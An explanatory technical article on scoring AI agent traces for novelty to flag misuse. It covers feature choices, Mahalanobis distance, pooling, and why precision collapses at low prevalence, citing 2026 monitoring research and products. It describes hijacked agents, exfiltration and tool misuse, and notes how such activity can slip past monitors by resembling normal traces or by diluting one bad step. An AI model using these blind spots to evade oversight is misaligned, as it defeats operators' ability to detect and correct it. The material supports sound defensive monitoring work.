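# Multivariate novelty scores for AI agent traces: how they work and where their assumptions fail

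## What a novelty score for agent traces is and how it is judged

A novelty score measures how much a new case differs from a reference set of ordinary cases. Here the cases are runs of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools (a database query, a payment system), reading the results and choosing the next call. A trace is the record of one run, including the tool calls, their arguments, the results and any text the system logged. A company that runs thousands of agent sessions a day cannot have people read every trace, so it scores the traces automatically and sends the highest-scoring ones to a reviewer.

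For example, a customer tells an online shop's customer-support agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent calls the order-lookup tool, which returns the item, price and delivery date. It makes a second tool call to open the refund policy, which allows refunds within 30 days, and a third to issue the refund. It then closes with a short reply. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on anomalies in agent runs, describes such a run as a series of steps, each consisting of a thought, an action and the resulting observation.

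A few thousand such traces from the same agent could serve as the reference set, which the detector's builder treats as normal and fits the score to. A trace in which the agent looks up forty customers' orders and emails the results to an outside address should score high against that set. Forty lookups might be normal for a different agent. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore recommends different measurements for each agent: outbound email volume and retrievals across customers for a support agent; commit rates and commands executed for a coding agent; and query volume and cross-table joins for a data-analysis agent.

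The AWS method checks each measurement separately and raises an alarm when one leaves its normal range. A multivariate score considers the measurements together, which can matter when each value is normal but the combination is rare. Suppose the shop's customers sometimes return items from six orders at once, so that the agent makes six lookups and six refunds. Six refunds and a single lookup are then each within the normal range. A trace with six refunds after a single lookup would pass both checks, although the reference set contains almost nothing like it.

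### Scoring without examples of misbehaviour

The standard way to build a detector is to train a classifier on labelled examples of good and bad cases, but bad cases are scarce for agents. *TrajAD* lists the lack of datasets that contrast normal and anomalous runs as the first obstacle in the field, since existing collections consist of exemplary runs for agents to imitate. It uses a procedure called "Perturb-and-Complete" to turn good runs into faulty ones, then trains on both. This works to the extent that real failures resemble the generated ones. The operator of a newly deployed agent may have no recorded attacks, and an attacker has a strong incentive to try something that isn't in any training set.

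A novelty score needs only ordinary traces, which accumulate from the first day of operation. Four families of score are in common use. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a trace is from the average of the reference set, after correcting for how much each feature varies and how features correlate. Neighbour and density scores measure how empty the region around a trace is, for instance by its distance to the closest reference traces. An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the data at random and scores a trace by how few cuts separate it from the rest. Learned scores come from a neural network trained on the reference set, and are often the network's error in reconstructing the trace.

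### Unusual traces and harmful traces

These calculations measure distance from the reference set, not harm. A reviewer who treats distance as proof of harm will flag harmless traces that are unusual and miss harmful ones that resemble the reference set.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes a user who asks an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory to show 100 items at a time. The agent then calls its listing tool repeatedly with different offsets until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The trace may contain no error or explicit policy breach, but the pattern of use is still unusual. The user could be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee doing a stocktake, and the tool calls would look the same in either case.

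Token volume is just as ambiguous, because a high count can come from either waste or useful work. AI providers often charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and an agent that keeps rewriting its own answers can run up a large bill for nothing. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a lawyer with a stack of contracts to review can also run up a large bill, but for useful work.

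The opposite error is harder to notice because nothing appears in the review queue. Suppose the kettle was never broken and the customer is lying. The agent makes the same three calls in the same order for a similar sum, so every measurement the shop has puts the trace in the middle of the reference set. Or suppose the agent has never done the 30-day check. Then the reference set is full of improper refunds, and a trace in which the agent does check the date looks unusual. A low novelty score means only that a trace resembles past traces. Somebody has to read some of those past traces to check whether they were acceptable.

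An operator can reasonably use the score to rank traces for inspection. The ranking is useful if bad traces are more common near the top than elsewhere, and the operator can measure how much more common they are.

### Measuring a detector

To turn a score into alerts, the operator picks a threshold and flags every trace that scores above it. Two rates describe the detector's performance on a test set in which people have labelled the bad traces. Recall is the share of bad traces it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal traces it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

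Research papers most often summarize performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad trace scores above a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every bad trace scores above every normal one.

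A reviewer working through the alerts cares about a different quantity, precision, which is the share of flagged traces that are bad. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all traces that are bad, and it is easy to derive. Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Out of $N$ traces, $\pi N$ are bad and the detector flags $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are normal, and the detector flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. So

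$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a company runs 5,000 agent sessions a day, each leaving one trace, and attackers hijack 10 of them, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. The detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Normal | about 250 | about 4,740 | 4,990 |

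The reviewers get about 258 alerts a day, and 8 of them catch real hijacked sessions, out of 10 that day, so precision is about 3%. At ten minutes an alert, reading them all takes 43 hours.

When bad traces are rare, precision is close to $\pi r/f$, and improvement has to come mainly from lowering the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 80% to 100% lifts precision only from 3.1% to 3.9%, while halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles it. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16%, some thirty times lower than the 5% in the example. Much of the practical difficulty of novelty detection lies in reaching such a low rate, because it depends on the most extreme one or two normal traces in a thousand, and a reference set holds the least information about those.

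AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on prevalence. If the scores of normal and hijacked traces follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.96. Most readers would consider that excellent, even though about 97% of the detector's alerts are false.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also misleads because it depends on the share of bad traces in the test set, which can differ greatly from the share in real traffic. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a paper on a small neural network for flagging agent runs in real time, reports an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. The example detector scores nearly as high, 0.86, on a test in which half the traces are bad. At the same threshold, its F1 falls to 0.06 on the company's real traffic, where 10 traces in 5,000 are bad. Anyone judging a published F1 or precision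 should first check the share of bad traces in the test.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts in security operations centres, the teams that triage a company's security alarms, rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. This is loose evidence, because the figures cover AI-related alerts in general rather than novelty scores on traces. But they suggest that single-digit precision is common for these teams and not specific to the worked example.

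### Monitoring in 2026

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is built around this problem. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyses traces in three layers. The first uses statistical and lightweight machine-learning models to pick out outliers from all traffic. The second examines each flagged session, gives a verdict on whether it is a threat and explains the verdict in plain language; Pogorelec describes this layer as reasoning by a language model. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The stated threats include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, cascading failures such as infinite loops, agents that abandon their assigned role, and runaway consumption of computing resources.

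Systems run a novelty score before a language-model judge because the score takes less computation. *Trajectory Guard* found that isolation forests and variational autoencoders (a type of learned score) run efficiently but miss nuances of meaning in a trace, while language models acting as judges reach an F1 of up to 0.95 and take 556 to 734 milliseconds. The first pass reduces the number of traces the judge has to read, from 5,000 a day to 258 in the worked example. If the judge then kept 90% of the real alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones (both numbers are invented for illustration), about 7 real and 12 false alerts would reach a person, and precision would rise from 3% to about 37%. The judge can't catch the two hijacked sessions that the first pass missed, because it never reads them. A first-layer score therefore needs high recall above all, and its false-positive rate can be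 higher than human reviewers could handle.

Google has released one test result for part of the system, a detector for wasted tokens. This detector also checks every session for warning signs and passes the odd ones to Gemini, Google's language model. On simulated reviews of legal documents, adding it raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, Pogorelec reports, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. This is a large gain in recall, and it required telling waste from demanding work, which a token count alone cannot do. However, Google staged the misuse and had described its type in advance, so the task was easier than catching misuse nobody has described. The result also doesn't establish the detector's precision in real use, which depends on how many real customers' sessions are wasteful.

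Google Cloud says its system gives each finding a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the session contains a true anomaly. A reviewer can treat a score of 0.9 as 90% precision only if about nine in ten findings with that score are real, and each customer would have to check this on its own traffic.

All of this happens after the agent has acted. The token detector runs about two minutes behind the conversation, so in the support example the refund would already have gone out. *TrajAD*, by contrast, specifies that the system should halt a run at the anomalous step, before the next step begins. Google handles known attacks separately from novelty. Its Agent Threat Detection product looks for recognised malicious activity, such as connections to known bad addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.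 Other vendors are entering the market. On October 21, 2026, the security company SentinelOne opened early access to a product that locates agents and detects or stops unintended and malicious activity, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access*.

Customers are less confident. In a survey that the security firm Abnormal AI published in November 2026, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agent activity, according to Geller (2026) in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in that answer. A month earlier it had expanded its range of AI security products, one of which is named AI Agent Security, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*. The responses are also hard to reconcile. About two in five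 respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at agent baselines, which leaves few between that group and the 46% who could not establish them. About 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour from software identities than from people, yet only about half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. These last figures come from Pogorelec (2026) in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*.

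The difficulty is believable even without the percentages. One healthcare security leader in the same article describes authorised users who open a system several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A rule that flags returns after long absences would flag these people for doing their jobs. Agents make this worse because they choose steps that nobody specified and may enter systems that the person who assigned the task never uses. The security chief of a software company describes AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, in which case it has no trace to score.

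## Turning a trace into numbers

A trace's contents depend on where the operator records it. Software running inside the agent can log every model call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, stores a run as nested "spans", one for each agent, model call or tool call. These spans may omit the text. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* include a set-up with content capture switched off, where the operator can see that a tool ran but not its arguments or results. The format is also unsettled, as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development". A software update could therefore change the numbers computed from a trace even if the agent behaves as before.

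A company that runs somebody else's agent may have less data about it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for this case. It uses only the order of the tool calls and each tool's input and output, recorded at a gateway that relays the calls. In the broken kettle example, a gateway would log the order lookup, the policy and the refund, but not the agent's prompt or its reasoning about the 30-day rule.

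### Action, session or agent

The operator also has to decide whether to score each action, each whole session (one trace), or everything an agent does in a period such as a day.

Scoring actions is the only option that lets the system block a refund before it goes out. But a long trace gives many chances for a false alarm. If 1% of normal actions exceed the threshold, and they do so independently, about 30% of normal 36-step traces will contain at least one alarm. Some misbehaviour also isn't visible in any single action. The loops and redundant steps in *TrajAD* are plausible one at a time. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on attacks that use only legitimate tools and routine operations. It tried nine step-level measures with three language models, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.73. When a language model instead rated whole traces on whether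 the agent had kept to its role, its goal and its evidence, AUROC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. That model was also given the user's task, which a novelty score usually isn't, so the extra information may explain part of the gain.

Reviewers can also use step scores to decide where to look in a long trace. In *TripletAD* (2026), which scores the steps of agent traces, one set of household tasks averages 30 steps per trace, so a random guess at the faulty step is right 3.3% of the time. Always naming the last step is an even simpler rule to compare against. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. In failed retail runs, the most unusual step matched the labelled error 12% of the time, while the last step matched it 96% of the time. By convention, most of those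 labels mark the point where the agent gave up, so the 96% reflects the labelling more than how agents fail.

Scoring an agent by the day helps detect slow misuse. If someone extracts one extra customer record in each of 200 sessions, every trace may look ordinary while the daily total looks odd. Outbound email volume, which AWS recommends tracking, works at this level. However, a single hijacked session can be hard to see in a day's total, and daily scoring makes the reference set smaller. Twenty agents produce 600 agent-days in a month, while the company with 5,000 sessions a day collects 150,000 traces.

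### Four kinds of feature

Most scores need a feature vector, a list of numbers with the same length for every trace.

**Tool counts**, the number of times a trace calls each tool, are the simplest representation. If the shop's agent has four tools (order lookup, refund policy, refund and email), the kettle trace becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). The trace that looks up forty customers and emails the results becomes (40, 0, 0, 1). These numbers are easy to understand, but a refund to a thief's account produces the same counts as a refund to the customer's.

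Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared features for detecting attacks that changed tool inputs, tool outputs or both. A neural network given tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each output reached an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks absent from its training data. Given the text of the calls instead, it reached 0.917. When the training and test sets shared the same tasks, the non-text features gave 0.898, which suggests that they mostly identify the task. Zavrak trained on labelled attacks, so these results show how much information the features hold, not how well a novelty score based on them would detect attacks. All the attacks ran on one language model, while the benign sessions came from eight, so the network may have partly relied on that model's style when given the text.

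**Behavioural summaries** describe the shape of a run: its length, the number of different tools, repeated calls, the size of tool outputs and the time taken. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 features covering tokens, delays, the path through the tools, prompts and model versions. The numbers of tool calls, total steps and unique steps ranked among the most important. This ranking is partly circular, because the team labelled a trace as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once. Their detectors tended to miss short runs that took a wrong path without looping or raising an error.

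The relationship between length and failure can even reverse from one domain to another. Naagarajan and Streif found that failing airline agents worked longer before giving up, so transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740. In retail, failing runs were slightly shorter and the AUROC was 0.456, a little worse than chance. A novelty score that measures distance in both directions doesn't assume that longer runs are worse.

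**Text embeddings** represent content as vectors, which a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Zavrak cut the arguments and the response of each call to their first 512 characters, then turned each into 384 numbers. Malicious instructions on the third page of a document would therefore never reach the detector. A detector using these embeddings caught 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that altered inputs alone, since changing one file path barely moves the vector. Naagarajan and Streif describe a similar case, in which an agent tried to exchange an order under the invented number #W0000000. The call's wording resembled any other exchange request, so its embedding stayed near the normal average. A simple addition for such cases would be a yes-or-no feature for whether each identifier appeared earlier in the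 trace.

**Internal activations** are the numbers inside the agent's own neural network as it processes text. They are available only to someone who runs the model, which in practice means an open model or the provider itself. Naagarajan and Streif read the activations of the final layer just before each action, 4,096 numbers per step for their smaller model. They compared each step with steps from successful runs:

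$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation vector at step $t$, $d$ is its length, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension in the reference set. A run's score is its largest $z_t$. On 660 runs, this score reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.551 for text embeddings.

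Whether activations beat text embeddings depends on the set-up. With GPT-4o playing the customer, text embeddings scored 0.805 and activations 0.781. With an open model playing the customer instead, text embeddings scored 0.547 and activations 0.810. Part of the activation signal came from length, and adjusting for length lowered the activation score from 0.787 to 0.679. On failures in which no tool returned an error, the score was 0.624. These tests used failures rather than attacks, so it is unknown whether activations would separate hijacked runs as well. A reviewer also can't read 4,096 activations to find out why a trace scored high, but can understand counts such as "40 lookups, 1 email".

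### Combining the steps

Embeddings and activations give one vector per step, so longer traces have more vectors. Pooling combines the steps into one vector or score for the whole trace, most often by averaging, which can hide a single bad step.

Take one feature. Suppose that at each step of a normal trace it varies around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the other steps. Now shift one of the $m$ steps by $\delta$. The average moves by $\delta/m$, while ordinary noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The ratio of the two is

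$$\frac{\delta/m}{\sigma/\sqrt{m}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{m}}.$$

A step $6\sigma$ from the mean would be easy to spot on its own. In a 36-step trace, it shifts the average by only one standard deviation of that average, and about one in six normal traces lies at least that far out on the same side.

Steps in one trace share a customer and a task, so their values tend to rise and fall together, and assuming independence understates the variance of their average. If every pair of steps has correlation $\rho$, that variance is $\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{m}+\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\rho\right]$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ however long the trace is. With $\rho = 0.1$, the $6\sigma$ step moves the average by less than half of the average's standard deviation.

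The alternative is to score each step and keep the maximum. The threshold then has to be higher, because the largest of 36 normally distributed values is usually well above the mean. A threshold of about $3.0\sigma$ would flag 5% of normal traces, and a $6\sigma$ step still exceeds it easily. However, the maximum works poorly when every step is only slightly abnormal. The table gives the recall of both methods under the same assumptions, with normally distributed noise and a 5% false-positive rate.

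| What is wrong in a 36-step trace | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One step is off by 6σ | 26% | over 99% |
| Every step is off by 0.5σ | 91% | 21% |

For this reason, *CLAD* (2026), a detector for compressed system logs, includes both a maximum to catch spikes, such as a previously unseen error message, and an average to catch diffuse changes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in classifiers that Google DeepMind trained on activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear classifier that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of such requests when they appeared in very long prompts full of code. Taking the maximum of a running average instead cut the misses to 1.73%, but raised the share of long harmless prompts flagged from 0.5% to 13.55%. One version based on a plain maximum flagged 82% of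 the harmless prompts. The team had set its thresholds on shorter prompts, and a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. The classifier they selected took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3.03% of the attack requests and flagged 1.23% of the harmless prompts.

The evidence for using the maximum is less clear for agent traces. *Trajectory Guard* attributes the failure of its pooled baselines to averaging. Naagarajan and Streif found that the maximum beat the average by 0.810 to 0.651 on one set of customer-service runs, but only by 0.781 to 0.762 on another. On arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer disturbs several steps mildly, averaging the three highest step scores often did better. *Knowledge-Guided Local-to-Global Anomaly Learning for Longitudinal Medication Trajectories* (2026) got its best account-level results from the top 20% of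 visits, with an AUROC of 0.771 against 0.763 for the maximum and 0.759 for the average. The margins are small, but averaging the few highest step scores looks like a sensible default when the form of misbehaviour is unknown.

Averaging the steps or taking their maximum can bias the score by trace length. The average of a 4-step trace has three times the noise of the average of a 36-step trace, so short harmless traces rise to the top of the ranking. Taking the maximum moves long harmless traces to the top instead. The operator can compare traces of similar length, or fit the score against the logarithm of length and rank by the residual, as Naagarajan and Streif did.

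### Scaling counts and keeping order

The features in one vector can have very different scales. A tool may return 300 characters or 300,000, while refunds per trace range from 0 to 6. Without scaling, output size would account for almost all of the distance between traces. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean in the reference set and divide by its standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation works poorly for counts and sizes with a few enormous values, because those values inflate the standard deviation until ordinary differences look negligible. Taking $\log(1+x)$ first helps, and adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined for zero counts. Going from no refunds to one then raises the feature by 0.69, about as much as going from 20 lookups to 40. Operators often want this, since the first use of a tool can matter as much as doubling the use of a common one. However, the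 logarithm also weakens the response to large values, so an agent that exports 2,000 records instead of its usual 1,000 raises the feature by only 0.69.

Zavrak instead capped output length at 10,000 characters and scaled it to between 0 and 1. This is a poor choice for spotting bulk exports because outputs of 10,000 and 10 million characters get the same value, whereas their natural logarithms are 9.2 and 16.1.

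Neither counts nor averages preserve order. An agent that issues the refund and then opens the refund policy still produces (1, 1, 1, 0). Liu and colleagues describe a real test in which a company's internal attack team hid a payload in a configuration file. The agent normally ran five stages, ending with a runtime check and then a report. The payload made the agent write the report before running the check. Every stage still ran once, so the tool counts didn't change. *TraceAegis*, which learns rules about order, caught 132 of the 140 path anomalies the team crafted.

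The simplest way to retain some order is to count pairs of consecutive calls, but 20 tools make 400 possible pairs, and most of the counts will be zero in any trace. For embeddings, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) joins five vectors: the mean, the standard deviation, and the first, middle and last steps. Each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of 3,840 per trace, yet swapping two other steps would not change any of them. Order features can also raise false alarms. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the clinic agent in *TraceAegis* can consult them in either order, so Liu and colleagues treat such tools as interchangeable.

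### Choosing the reference traces

Suppose the shop's agent answers a delivery question in half of its traces, using about 3 tool calls, and settles a supplier claim in the other half, using about 21. The average is 12 calls, with a standard deviation of about 9. A trace with 12 calls lies at the average, although neither task takes 12. If a delivery question takes 21 calls, something has gone badly wrong, but the trace is only one standard deviation from the average, the same as a typical supplier claim. The reference set contains two clusters, and a score based on a single average measures distance from a point in the empty space between them.

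Text embeddings seem to work less well when runs from different domains are combined. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, they had an AUROC of 0.694 on airline runs and 0.612 on retail runs, but 0.551 on the two together. Combining the domains barely affected activations, which had AUROCs of 0.783, 0.794 and 0.787 respectively. Liu and colleagues had a related problem with rules. Without a step that split each trace into separate workflows, their system merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled pattern, and F1 on the clinic data fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with one language model and from 0.948 to 0.499 with another.

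A separate reference set for each agent is nearly always right when agents have different tools or run on different models. *TripletAD* fits one detector per agent type, and Naagarajan and Streif conclude that each deployment needs its own calibration. Splitting further by task makes sense if the tasks form distinct clusters and each has enough traces. The number of traces needed depends on the score. Naagarajan and Streif's score estimates only a mean and a standard deviation per dimension, and it kept an AUROC above 0.8 with as few as five successful runs. Scores that also estimate how features vary together need far more.

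The task label should come from something fixed before the agent acts, such as the form the customer filled in. If the operator instead labels traces by the tools the agent used, a trace in which an attacker hijacks a delivery question to make the agent export customer records may get the same label as legitimate exports and look normal.

The operator also has to choose which past runs count as normal. Naagarajan and Streif use only runs whose outcome shows they succeeded. The shop could similarly use only refunds that passed a later audit, which would keep improper ones out. But agents succeed more often on easy tasks. Only 64 of the 660 customer-service runs succeeded, and on a newer version of the benchmark the successes were too few and unrepresentative to build a stable reference. An operator who keeps only successes should therefore check that they include difficult but legitimate requests,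 or the detector will flag those requests.

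## Mahalanobis distance

Once every reference trace is a feature vector, an obvious novelty score is the distance from their average. Straight-line distance is a poor choice because it ignores how features vary together. An agent that makes more tool calls usually uses more tokens too, so a trace that is high on both is less surprising than a trace that is high on one and low on the other. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a trace with feature vector $x$, its square is

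$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the reference set and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. The operator computes both once. Scoring a new trace then takes a subtraction and a matrix multiplication.

The formula is easier to read after a change of axes. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the reference traces are uncorrelated. If $l_i$ is the trace's offset from the average along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference set in that direction, then

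$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term is the square of the number of standard deviations between the trace and the average in one direction. $D$ is therefore the ordinary distance from the trace to the average, measured in standard deviations along uncorrelated directions.

Take two features, tool calls and tokens, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Then

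$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reference traces have a variance of 1.9 in the direction where calls and tokens rise together, and 0.1 in the uncorrelated direction where calls rise while tokens fall. The trace (2, 2) lies 2.83 units from the centre in the first direction, which is about 2.1 standard deviations. The trace (1, −1) is half as far from the centre, at 1.41 units, but this is about 4.5 standard deviations because reference traces vary so little in the second direction.

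| Trace (tool calls, tokens) | Straight-line distance | $D^2$ if the correlation is ignored | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 8 | 4.2 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 | 20 |

If the features of ordinary traces follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 99.9% of ordinary traces have a $D^2$ below 13.8. About 12% exceed 4.2, so (2, 2) is unremarkable, while about one in 22,000 exceeds 20. The 99.9% cutoff rises to 29.6 for ten features and 45.3 for twenty. At 5,000 traces a day, it should produce about five false alarms daily, although heavy-tailed features such as token counts will produce more.

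Apart from a constant factor, Naagarajan and Streif's step score is this formula with all correlations set to zero. In the table's third column, that simplification reverses the ranking and leaves both traces below the cutoff. Its advantage is that the operator has far fewer numbers to estimate.

$\Sigma$ cannot be inverted if the features include a redundant one, such as the total number of tool calls alongside a count for each tool, or one that never varies, such as the count for a tool that no reference trace used. The operator should drop the redundant total. For calls to the unused tool, the operator should write a separate rule, because the reference set gives no variance by which to judge them.

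### Assumptions behind the formula

Traces with the same $D^2$ lie on an ellipse around the average, or on an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The score therefore assumes that the reference traces form one elliptical cluster that thins out evenly from its centre.

If the traces fall into known classes, such as delivery questions and supplier claims, each class can have its own average. The usual score is then the distance from a trace to the nearest average, computed with a single covariance matrix for all classes. Pooling the classes provides more data for estimating the matrix, but assumes that every class has the same spread.

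Suppose the shop's delivery questions average 3 tool calls with a standard deviation of 1, and its supplier claims average 21 with a standard deviation of 4. The two are equally common, so their shared standard deviation is about 2.9. A delivery question with 9 calls is 6 standard deviations above the average for its type, while a supplier claim with 29 calls is only 2 above. With the shared standard deviation, these distances become 2.1 and 2.7, so the supplier claim gets the higher score even though it is less unusual for its type.

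The third assumption is that the covariance matrix is well estimated. With 20 features the matrix has 210 distinct entries, and errors in the smallest variances distort the distance most because the formula divides by them.

### Lee and colleagues' method and why it works

Mahalanobis distance dates from the 1930s. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made it popular for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising inputs drawn from a different source than the training data. The method uses the activations of a late layer in a trained image classifier as the feature vector and scores each new image by its distance to the nearest class average, with one covariance matrix for all classes.

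They justified this by a link to how classifiers work. Suppose the features of class $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\beta_c$ be the share of images in that class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac12 \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c\right).$$

The exponent is linear in $x$, as in the final softmax layer of an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues inferred that a trained classifier's features might follow such distributions. This is suggestive but not proof, because other distributions can lead to the same final layer.

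Their first test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to detect pictures of house numbers as foreign. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's own confidence and 0.967 for ODIN, an improved confidence score. Two additions raised the distance's AUROC to 0.991. One changes every pixel slightly to move the image closer to the nearest class before scoring, and the other combines distances from several layers. In another test, with a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, the full method detected 90.9% of foreign images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

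A trace detector will probably perform closer to the plain result, because tool calls can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can, and the weights for combining layers came from a classifier trained on validation examples. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) shows how much those examples matter. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the full method's AUROC on photographs of scenes was 0.982 when its tuning data included such photographs, but 0.434, worse than chance, when the tuning data contained house numbers instead. Lee and colleagues also report a version tuned without foreign images, which is the relevant one for an operator with no recorded attacks.

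Kamoi and Kobayashi also doubted the original explanation, because the method worked even though the classes clearly didn't share a covariance matrix. They split the 512 directions of the CIFAR-10 network's features by variance. The nine directions with the most variance held about 70% of it, but gave an AUROC of only 0.881 for detecting images of house numbers. The other 503 gave 0.941, slightly better than all 512. A similar split for classification had the opposite result. Nine directions were enough to classify 94.1% of images correctly, the same as all 512, while the rest gave 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

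So the distance worked mainly because of information the classifier barely used. This is possible because the exponent of each normal distribution contains the term $-\tfrac12 x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared. Training a classifier therefore does little to constrain that term, but the novelty score keeps it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* found something similar in language models, where the most informative anomalies lay in dimensions that normally vary little.

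Mahalanobis distance may not need class labels. When Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the ten class averages with one overall average, AUROC stayed at 0.939. This is encouraging for agent traces, which seldom have labels.

### Directions that carry no signal

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines a harder case than telling house numbers from CIFAR photographs, which look nothing alike. A network trained on CIFAR-100 had to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign, though the two collections look alike and differ in their classes. The CIFAR-10 photographs had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, but about the same distances in the remaining directions. Because the score adds up all directions, the remaining ones obscured the difference, and the AUROC was 0.750.

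Under a Gaussian distribution, each direction adds 1 on average to a normal trace's $D^2$, with a variance of 2. Ten uninformative directions therefore add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and 500 add noise with a standard deviation of about 32. A trace that is five standard deviations out in one informative direction gains 25 points in either case, which is easy to see with 10 uninformative directions but easy to miss with 500.

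Their correction, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

$$\text{RMD}_k = D_k^2 - D_0^2.$$

$D_k^2$ is the squared distance to class $k$, and $D_0^2$ is the squared distance to a background distribution fitted to all the training data without class labels. The score is the smallest value of $D_k^2 - D_0^2$ over the classes. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class and background distributions are nearly the same, so their contributions to the score nearly cancel. AUROC rose to 0.811. In a simulation where only one dimension separated foreign data from normal data, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

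The gain from relative distance depends on the features. With features from a general-purpose text model, it raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 on requests to a virtual assistant. After the team trained that model further to classify the requests, plain distance reached 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. The team suggests that this training removed most of the uninformative variation. An operator who embeds traces with an off-the-shelf model therefore has more to gain from relative distance.

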